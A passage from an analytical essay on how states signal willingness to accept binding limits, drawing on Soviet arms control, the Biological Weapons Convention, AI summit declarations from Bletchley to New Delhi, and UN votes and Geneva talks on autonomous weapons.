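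Now suppose the concession is a pause in testing, with the same gains but losses of only 1 and 2. Both types then expect a net gain, so both will pause and the rival learns nothing. On this reasoning, Washington was right to be unimpressed by the 1985 moratorium and to take the withdrawal of tanks more seriously. But even the withdrawal would reveal nothing if the unwilling state had enough to gain from lulling its rival.

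Kydd argues that Gorbachev persuaded even very suspicious observers because he kept doing things an expansionist leader would not have done. Scholars dispute how far this persuasion went. *The End of the Cold War*, a study of how each side judged the other's intentions between 1985 and 1990, contrasts the view of "intentions optimists" that the two governments came to trust each other with the view that they remained uncertain.

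### Whether the motive matters

Many scholars think that Gorbachev made concessions because the Soviet economy could no longer support the competition. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth discuss these economic constraints in Wohlforth's edited volume *Cold War Endgame*. Others give more weight to ideas and personal relations. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, describes the end of the Cold War as a process of growing trust. Wittner notes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and two of his senior colleagues denied having been overawed by American military power. Their denial does not rule out the economic explanation, since the Soviet government could have been short of money without being afraid of the American military.

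The motive matters less to the receiver than participants in the debate suggest. A state that would accept binding limits because it is poor is still willing to accept them, and destroying a missile removes it whatever the reason.

Poverty does change the inference. It makes some concessions easier. An army that cannot find recruits loses little by shrinking, so the cut is weaker evidence of the state's intentions. Poverty may also be temporary. A state that holds back because it is weak may stop doing so when it recovers, so a rival should prefer concessions that would be slow to undo. But economic decline explains the troop cuts better than it explains the decision to admit inspectors, which saved no money. A poor state with hostile plans would have had every reason to keep its secrets.

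### A treaty that a cheat could sign

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain proposed it, and Moscow opposed the idea until 1971. According to an account by Milton Leitenberg for CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Washington and Moscow then negotiated the final text and removed a ban on research and a system of on-site verification from the British draft. States began signing on 10 April 1972, and the treaty came into force on 26 March 1975, with the Soviet Union among its members.

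At the end of 1971, just before signing, the Soviet Central Committee approved a huge expansion of its offensive programme. Ken Alibek, a former senior official of the programme who defected to the United States, writes in *Biohazard* that its central organisation, Biopreparat, ran research, testing and production at more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. By his account the work went on for about twenty years, so Gorbachev's government was still violating the ban on biological weapons while it accepted binding limits on missiles and admitted inspectors.

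Other states could not tell from the signature whether Moscow was honest, because both honest and dishonest states had reason to sign. Neither an honest state that did not want such weapons nor a dishonest one that would face no inspections gave up anything by signing. The dishonest state even stood to gain more, since its rivals might disarm. The removal of on-site verification did not reveal Moscow's intentions either, because the United States had also agreed to it, despite having ended its own offensive programme in 1969.

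The lack of inspection also hurt the United States. The American renunciation was real, but Moscow had no way to check it, and Soviet officials wrongly believed that the Americans were cheating too. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports the view of Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas that false stories spread by American intelligence encouraged this belief, which may have led Moscow to expand its anthrax production.

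### Whether treaties constrain states or screen them

Most states keep most of the treaties they sign. This could mean that treaties constrain them, or only that states sign treaties they already intended to follow. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to tell these explanations apart using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, whose signatories promise not to restrict payments for foreign trade and other current transactions. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of their yearly observations, compared with 76% for other members.

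Much of the change behind that gap came before countries signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% starting about four years before they signed, partly because the Fund usually urged countries to sign only once they had removed their restrictions. An earlier study by Beth Simmons controlled for measurable differences between signatories and other countries and still found signatories up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. Von Stein also corrected for differences that can't be measured, such as a government's commitment to open markets. The estimated effect then fell to 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions and to almost nothing after that.

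von Stein concludes that Article VIII works mainly as a screen. The effort needed to qualify keeps out governments that would not comply, so membership is informative even if the legal promise has little force of its own.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them, since a government that has taken on burdens to join still has a reputation to lose. They also object to von Stein's statistics. When they held her other modelling choices fixed, correcting for selection lowered the estimated effect in the first year only from 13.7 points to 9.8. They then compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and got results close to Simmons's original figure.

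The size of the constraining effect therefore remains open, and currency rules are very different from arms control. But both sides of the debate agree that a treaty screens its members when joining requires a sacrifice. The INF Treaty required its parties to destroy missiles and admit inspectors, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention required nothing that would burden a state planning to cheat. A state's conduct in the years before it signs is also informative. Countries were removing restrictions before they accepted Article VIII, while Moscow was enlarging its biological weapons programme before it signed the Convention.

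### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

A state that is willing to keep an agreement may still refuse inspection, so a refusal does not prove bad faith. Coe and Vaynman show why with a model in which one state could arm in secret and the other wants to monitor it. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the agreement.

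The first requirement sets a minimum level of monitoring. Suppose that a secret programme costs 1 and has a 20% chance of succeeding before the rival can react, and that success is worth 35 more to the cheat than being caught. Cheating then brings an expected gain of 6. If the agreement is worth 10, and the cheat loses it when the programme either succeeds or is detected, monitoring has to detect at least half of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. The second requirement sets a maximum. If the inspected state can safely allow inspections that detect up to 70% of attempts, the two sides can agree on any level between 50% and 70%. If the safe limit is 40%, no agreement is possible, even between states that would both prefer one.

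Iraq is their starkest case. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein feared for his life, with some reason. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq most wanted to protect his palaces and the office that ran his personal security, which was also responsible for concealing weapons. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

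Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its land and air forces because its stocks of war material had run so low that the Admiralty wanted nobody to see them. The great powers did manage to limit battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. Countries later used satellites to check compliance with the missile limits of the 1970s.

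A state's refusal of inspection is therefore weaker evidence when inspectors would also see other secrets, a problem that War on the Rocks, a defence publication, also raises for AI. The refusal is stronger evidence when the state has rejected a method designed to protect those secrets, like the sensor at the missile plant.

### Three features to look for

The Soviet cases suggest judging an act by what the state loses, what its rival can see, and how hard the act is to reverse.

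| Soviet act | Military or economic loss | What Washington could see | Difficulty of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1985–87 | Small at first, growing as American tests continued | Most tests, through earthquake sensors | Low |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 1,846 missiles and some secrecy | Destruction of the missiles, with inspectors present | High |
| Troop cuts, announced 1988 | About a tenth of the armed forces | Nothing at first, then the withdrawals | Moderate, and higher for dismantled tanks |
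| Signing the Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | Almost nothing | None, since Moscow never stopped |

In AI, a state would take a real loss by delaying an important system or by giving up income or a military use. The loss has to matter at least as much to a state unwilling to cooperate as to a willing one. Giving up a project the government had already decided to cancel would not count.

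An act is visible if the rival can check it for itself. Praise from third countries and announcements by the government that claims to have acted are no substitute for that check.

How hard an act is to reverse depends on how long it would take to undo and whether the rival would notice in time to respond. No act is permanent. The United States, for example, left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. But the Soviet Union would have needed years to replace the missiles it destroyed under the treaty, whereas a laboratory can restart a paused training run in a day.

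## Declarations at AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

No declaration that governments have adopted at an AI summit since 2023 is legally binding, and none provides for inspectors or penalties. The declarations are weaker than the Biological Weapons Convention, which imposed a legal duty, though the Soviet Union violated it. Washington and Beijing have signed some of the declarations and not others. Because signing commits a state to so little, a refusal to sign needs explaining.

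| Text | What signatories undertook | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action on military AI, February 2023 | To promote responsible military use | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | To apply a list of safeguards to their own forces | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | To study the risks of advanced AI together | Endorsed | Endorsed |
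| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | To work on thresholds for severe risk | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action on military AI, September 2024 | To follow principles that included human control of nuclear weapons | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | To promote inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| A Coruña text on military AI, February 2026 | To follow 20 principles for military use | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
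| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | To take note of several voluntary initiatives | Endorsed | Endorsed |

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain devoted the first summit to frontier AI, a term for the most capable general-purpose models. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to study the risks together, develop their own safety policies, support international research and meet again. But they would act only "as appropriate", and their approaches could differ "based on national circumstances", so it would be very hard to show that any of them had broken its commitments.

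Even a state unwilling to cooperate would have signed the Bletchley Declaration, because signing required it to give up nothing. China also gained some standing at a meeting where Britain, the host, was keeping it at a distance. The Japan Times (2023) reported that a Chinese vice minister attended the ministerial session on the second day, although Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants and the group photograph did not include China.

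The United States also joined a more practical text on testing new models, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China is not among the countries listed, but that hardly shows it refused to join. Britain had invited it only to the ministerial meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

Cheap talk may still be sincere. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies. It left out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own public, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Both governments therefore probably meant much of what they said about risk at Bletchley. However, shared concern doesn't mean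 that either government would accept limits, and the documents date from April 2024 or earlier, before Donald Trump returned to the White House.

The most concrete follow-up was the creation of government institutes to test AI models. The United States announced one at the summit. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it still convenes an international network of such institutes, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the center announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. China announced its own body around the time of the Paris summit, though CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*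 notes that it works somewhat differently from the American and British institutes.

These bodies require money and staff, which makes them better evidence of concern than the signatures. But Washington announced its institute during the summit, so it must have planned the institute beforehand. A government that wants to know what its companies are building has reason to set up such an institute with or without a declaration. As with the currency rules von Stein studied, the signatory seems to have promised something it already intended to do.

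### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit produced one text for leaders and another for ministers. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists ten countries, including the United States, and the European Union as parties to the leaders' text. They called for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values", which China would have been unlikely to accept. China did not have to decide because the hosts, South Korea and Britain, had again invited it only to the ministers' meeting.

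China's absence from the ministers' text is harder to explain. The United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed it. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* confirms that China attended in person and joined the discussions on safety, but does not explain why China is missing from the list of signatories.

Objections to human rights language are an unlikely reason, because China had accepted similar language at Bletchley. Britain had hosted that summit too, and China's government had not changed in the six months between the two summits. But the undertakings had become more specific. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), governments recognised their role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of risky frontier models developed in their own territory. They also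 planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe, and to share evaluation data through their safety institutes or similar bodies.

Beijing may therefore have expected these words to bring outside scrutiny of Chinese models. If so, its absence from the Seoul list is evidence that it was reluctant to accept limits, but only weak evidence. Brazil and Ireland were also on the Bletchley list but not the Seoul one, and few observers would conclude that either country is hostile to AI safety. Zhipu AI, a major Chinese developer, joined the companies' pledges at the same summit, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out, so Beijing was evidently not trying to keep Chinese organisations out of the process altogether.

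Seoul also produced the closest thing to a checkable promise in the civilian series. Ministers there stated an "ambition" to develop proposals on thresholds for consideration before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and only notes the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits. By then France had moved the agenda from safety to investment and adoption, and the American administration that signed in Seoul had left office. The undertaking lapsed without any visible penalty for the governments that had made it, so it does not seem to have tied their hands.

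One promise that governments made in Seoul, to support further scientific reports on AI risk, did produce a result. An international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first full report a week before the Paris summit.

### Paris, February 2025

The Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists priorities such as wider access to AI, sustainability and international coordination. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs that signed it, including China. The United States and Britain declined. The statement's most tangible project was a platform to support AI in the public interest, and neither the United States nor China was among the nine founding countries. In most of the rest of the statement, signatories "recognize", "note" or "look forward to" something. European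 governments approved it as a non-binding instrument, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

The United States did not immediately explain why it refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). CSIS attributes the refusal to reported American objections to the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

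The statement contained no restrictions, so it is hard to believe the administration feared it would restrict American AI companies. The United States had signed more specific undertakings in Seoul nine months earlier. The administration may have worried that repeated declarations would eventually become rules. That would fit Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned against excessive regulation and said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*.

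Rivalry with China is a weaker explanation. Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris* records Vance's promise to block "hostile foreign adversaries" from turning AI into a weapon. But a year later the same administration endorsed the New Delhi text alongside China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, so sharing a list with adversaries cannot have been an insurmountable objection.

The change of government better explains the refusal. Trump had taken office three weeks earlier, and Worldcrunch described the statement as the first international document drafted since then. Diplomats usually settle such texts over several weeks, so the new administration inherited a draft full of language it opposed at home. On this account, the refusal is much stronger evidence of the administration's politics than of whether it would accept a limit that also bound China.

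Britain's refusal shows that an observer can learn little from a missing signature alone. A British spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, had also urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. A government that wanted binding limits could therefore have refused for the opposite reason to Washington's, and an observer could not tell the two refusals apart from the list of signatories.

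China's signature is also poor evidence that it would accept limits. Signing required no sacrifice from Beijing and let it appear cooperative beside an American refusal that dominated the news. A Chinese government with no intention of accepting limits would also have had reason to sign.

Signing also made no obvious difference to later participation. The signatories in Paris reaffirmed a commitment to begin a UN dialogue on AI governance. The United States had refused to sign, but it took part at working level when the dialogue first met in July 2026.

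### New Delhi, February 2026

The United States and China are both on the official list of endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The list has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Early reports disagreed about the total. On 21 February, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and international organisations.

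Endorsers "take note of" or "recognize" initiatives for sharing tools, training workers and spreading the use of AI. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in this short text. The text does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "governance" or "human rights", all of which appear in the Bletchley Declaration. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy DGA Group, reports that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons". It also notes the absence of "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech.

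Negotiators had settled most of the declaration's wording before the summit. A revised draft dated 10 February, which the Council of the European Union circulated as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final version almost word for word. The declaration came out a day later than expected, according to Fortune (2026), but its substance did not change during the delay.

The American signature in New Delhi helps to explain the refusal in Paris. The same administration was in office both times, but the New Delhi text left out the language on inclusivity, sustainability and international governance that Washington had reportedly objected to in Paris. This supports the view that the main obstacle in Paris was a new government's objection to the wording. India's importance as a partner and a market for American technology may also have made Washington more willing to sign.

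China's endorsement took even less effort. TIME described the country as "all but absent" from the summit, held during the week of Chinese New Year.

Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led the American delegation, indicated US policy more clearly than the signature did. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the summit (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, White House). He also told other governments that putting their own people first did not mean joining "purely symbolic" international efforts. Brookings suggests that the endorsement might show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though the administration rejects binding international rules.

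That seems right, but it has little bearing on willingness to accept binding limits. The speech is more relevant, because a government hoping to look ready for limits would not have said this in front of delegates from dozens of countries, many of which want international rules. But Kratsios had another reason to say it, since he was there to promote American AI exports and wanted buyers to associate them with national independence. He was also objecting to "global governance", and a government could reject a world body for AI and still accept a limit negotiated directly with Beijing.

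The clearest American follow-up in this area came in June 2026, when Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme under which AI developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The order is compatible with the New Delhi text, which favours voluntary, industry-led measures, but it also matches what the administration wanted anyway. The declaration calls for so little that almost any American policy would have been compatible with it.

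### Military AI, from The Hague to A Coruña

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" there. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* describes it as modest and without legal commitment.

The United States used the same summit to launch its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and issued a revised version that November. Endorsing states agree to review military AI for compliance with international law, test it rigorously, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off systems that act in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but China is not among them.

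The declaration has no means of enforcement, and it required little new of Washington because it largely restates the Pentagon's existing policy. The first version also included a more sensitive promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Washington removed it from the revised version. China's absence is equally weak evidence about its intentions. Beijing had an obvious reason not to endorse principles that its main rival had based on its own policy, whatever it thought of them.

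The American record since then shows how little the declaration constrains Washington. Many of its safeguards also appear in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days and to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The update may tighten or loosen the safeguards, but Trump did not need the consent of any other endorsing state to order it.

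Delegates at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, went further with a Blueprint for Action that covered compliance with international law, human oversight and risk assessment. It also included a pledge to keep human control "for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment" (GZERO Media, 2024). The United States endorsed the Blueprint, but China did not. Fox News (2024) reported that China's reasons remained unclear, while the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) called them "likely" strategic.

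A plausible reason China stayed out is that the new text was more detailed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that the first summit had been more about "creating shared understanding" and that countries were now moving towards action. In both May and September 2024, China stayed out of a text that was more specific than one it had accepted the year before. The nuclear pledge can't have been unacceptable in principle, because Xi Jinping affirmed a similar one with President Biden two months after the September summit. Beijing may have preferred to make that concession directly to Washington, where it could hope for something in return. Dislike of the hosts is not a very convincing explanation either, because South Korea and the Netherlands had jointly run the summit in The Hague, where China endorsed the result.

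Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, and refusals in September were common. About 60 of the roughly 100 countries present adopted the Blueprint, and India and Israel were among those that did not. If 35% of willing states and 45% of unwilling ones stayed out of such a text, then in the earlier example of 1,000 states, of which 300 are willing, 105 willing and 315 unwilling states would refuse. A refusal would lower the probability that a state is willing only from 30% to 25%. These percentages are illustrative, but such a common choice would not reveal much unless the two types behaved quite differently.

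Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, endorsed its 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Neither the United States nor China endorsed them. China had also declined to endorse the Seoul text. The United States had endorsed both earlier REAIM texts under Biden, so the change of government is again the simplest explanation for its refusal.

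But the Trump administration endorsed the New Delhi text about two weeks after declining the A Coruña principles, so it was not refusing every declaration out of habit. The New Delhi text was civilian and required almost nothing of the United States, while critics could have quoted the military principles from A Coruña against particular American weapons. The choice suggests that Washington saw at least some cost in endorsing those principles, if only embarrassment. China made the same two choices that month, possibly for the same reason.

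## Votes and resolutions at the United Nations

UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so a state that ignores one breaks no law. Unless members adopt a text by consensus, the Assembly votes and records which states were for, against or abstaining. This gives resolutions one advantage over summit declarations as evidence, because an observer seldom has to guess whether a missing name means a refusal.

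### Two resolutions in 2024

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus on 21 March 2024, according to *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议* (王 2026), a China News Service report. The United States led the drafting, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese draft, also by consensus, with the United States among more than 140 co-sponsors.

The American resolution was about how people build and use AI. In it, the Assembly encouraged governments to promote testing before release and called on them not to use systems that nobody could operate in line with human rights law. The Chinese resolution was about access to AI, and in it the Assembly called for help to developing countries with training and infrastructure, and for an open and non-discriminatory business environment. That last phrase suited Beijing, which objects to American export controls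 on advanced chips.

The United States and China gave up little by supporting both texts, and even a state with no intention of accepting limits would have co-sponsored them. Neither text covered military AI or provided any means of checking what states did. China's support for the US text in March also gave the United States a reason to support China's in July, and a vote against helping poorer countries would have annoyed many governments whose goodwill both powers wanted.

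Neither government seems to have changed its conduct after the resolutions. Washington tightened its chip controls on China in December 2024. It regards them as security measures and would deny that they conflict with the July resolution. Human rights groups accuse China of using facial recognition to track Uyghurs, and Beijing defends the practice as lawful policing. The resolutions created no body that could settle either dispute.

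### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 governments agreed to set up a UN scientific panel on AI and a recurring discussion among states, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the details, and the General Assembly created both by consensus in August 2025. The Trump administration, by then in office for seven months, did not force a vote, though it could have.

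A month later, Michael Kratsios of the White House told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The next day, the United States skipped the Dialogue's launch. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that no other country objected, and that Washington could have treated the Dialogue as a diplomatic gesture with little downside.

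Even an unwilling state would have sent somebody to the launch if it cared about looking willing, so the administration evidently saw little value in that, at least at the UN. CSIS says the administration took this position because it believed international rules would slow American innovation and give China influence, and because it preferred to spread American standards by exporting American technology. These objections, like Kratsios's later speech in New Delhi, concern a world body and not a deal with Beijing. Kratsios's description of existential risk from AI as an "ideological fixation" matters more here, because a government that doubts a danger has little reason to accept limits to avoid it. That view did not rule out all cooperation, since the same administration agreed to the alert channel with Beijing a year later.

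China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the same Security Council meeting that countries should develop norms for AI by international consensus. He also condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to the American export controls. Calling for consensus carried little risk for China, because a consensus process would let it block any rule it dislikes. CSIS also expects such a process to dilute American influence.

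The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Attending did not commit participants to anything, and the scientific panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations in its first report. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke for the United States about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The administration had previously been absent, and it promised nothing new when it attended.

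At a separate UN summit in Geneva that week, a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative for organisations to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. This could be useful, but Beijing would send a much stronger signal by letting foreign evaluators test Chinese models before release. Later in July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO, China's own AI organisation.

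In consultations before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the other groups, such as companies and civil society, put safety first. This suggests that a state can earn goodwill from other governments at the UN by offering training and equipment, without limiting its own AI. Other members would also find it hard to punish the United States or China. The panel's report estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

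Consensus on the UN's role has since broken down. In November 2026 a committee of the Assembly approved a Russian draft on the subject by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*). The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. The European Union said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the substantive discussions had begun, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. Western governments have generally supported the panel and the Dialogue, so a vote against this draft is poor evidence that they oppose AI governance.

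### American and Chinese votes on autonomous weapons

The UN General Assembly has voted every year since 2023 on a resolution about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The 2023 and 2024 votes below come from the roll calls for the Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The 2025 votes come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

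| Date of vote | Main request | United States | China | Russia | For, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | A UN report on states' views | For | Abstained | Against | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2 December 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | For | Abstained | Against | 166, 3, 15 |
| 1 December 2025 | Completion of draft elements in Geneva, "with a view to future negotiations" | Against | Abstained | Against | 164, 6, 7 |

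Support for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons has remained high. In committee, where members vote first, it rose from 156 states in 2025 to 163 in 2026, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, both by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

The United States probably reversed its position in 2025 partly because the resolution had moved closer to treaty negotiations, but other votes suggest that its change of government mattered more. On the same day, it voted against a resolution on military AI whose main effect was to convene informal exchanges in Geneva, which seem unlikely to have threatened any military programme. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined it in voting against, while 167 states voted in favour.

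The administration has also reversed US positions unrelated to AI. In October 2026, a UN committee approved a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms by 178 votes to 1, with only the United States against. The committee had adopted the resolution by consensus every year from 2022 to 2025, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択* (2026). Because the United States opposes so many UN texts, its vote against one on AI is weaker evidence of its position on AI.

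American policy on autonomous weapons changed less than the votes did. The Biden administration, which supported the resolutions of 2023 and 2024, did not want a treaty either, and in December 2021 it had proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. Neither resolution required a treaty, so the votes for them were not evidence that the United States would accept binding limits.

In 2023 Russia's delegate told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that Russia opposed the resolution because it would undermine the expert group already discussing these weapons in Geneva. But Russia refused to negotiate in Geneva when it had the chance in November 2026, which suggests that the forum was not its only concern.

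China, too, has long called Geneva the right place for these talks, but it abstained in 2025 on a General Assembly resolution that urged states to finish the work there. The resolution also encouraged exchanges elsewhere, so a dislike of other forums could explain some of China's caution. But China may also have been reluctant to endorse future negotiations, even though it has said since 2018 that it wants a ban.

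### The weapons that China would ban

In April 2018 China told the Geneva expert group that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not propose to ban their development. That month it also submitted a paper listing five basic characteristics of such a weapon:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
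- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and can develop beyond what humans expect.

If the ban applies only to weapons with all five characteristics, it would cover almost nothing an army would want. Commanders have little use for a weapon that they cannot stop and that cannot tell enemy soldiers from their own, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. A swarm of drones that finds and attacks tanks by itself would fall outside the definition if an operator could recall it. China kept this approach in 2022, when it proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons with much the same characteristics and to regulate "acceptable" ones.

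China can therefore support a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to need, and gain credit with the many countries that want one. This position would attract a state unwilling to accept limits, but a willing state might also hold it, perhaps hoping to agree on the worst weapons first and extend the ban later. China's support would be evidence that it is willing to accept limits if Beijing widened its definition to include weapons that its own forces are developing. A ban on development would constrain a state more than a ban on use, because a state with a finished weapon in storage can start using it at any time.

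### Geneva, November 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties include the United States, China and Russia. The parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. In 2023 they told their experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By September 2025, 42 countries considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

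The experts finished in September 2026 with an agreed definition of autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described this as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The convention's parties met on 16 November to decide what to do next. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against.

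The governments' opening positions were far apart.

- **The pro-treaty majority** wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian.
- **The United States** opposed a binding treaty. Edwards reports that Stop Killer Robots counted it, with Israel and Russia, among the dozen or so countries against one.
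- **Russia** resisted negotiations of any kind. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to them.
- **China** had its long-standing proposal for a ban on the narrow class of weapons it had defined.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority gave way during the last night. It first replaced a binding protocol with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the draft was still a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30 both were gone. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

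The Jerusalem Post's headline on the result, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, emphasised the new talks, while the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasised the lack of a firm commitment. Both are accurate. The parties have moved from drafting elements of an instrument, under the 2023 mandate, to drafting the instrument itself, but they have not decided whether it will be binding.

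Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. That opposition is more informative than agreement would have been, because under the consensus rule an unwilling state could have appeared cooperative by agreeing to negotiate a binding protocol and then blocked the result. Neither government did this. Their open opposition is fairly strong evidence that the current US administration does not want binding limits on autonomous weapons. It is weaker evidence about limits on other uses of AI, which might disadvantage the United States less or constrain China more.

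Løvold says the United States and Russia weakened the text but does not mention China. If China did stay out of the dispute, that would be only weak evidence that it wanted a treaty, because a government that expects another to use its veto can let a proposal fail without opposing it. China's position will become clearer if Russia drops its objections, because Beijing would then have to accept a binding text or block it openly.

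### Whether a vote ties hands

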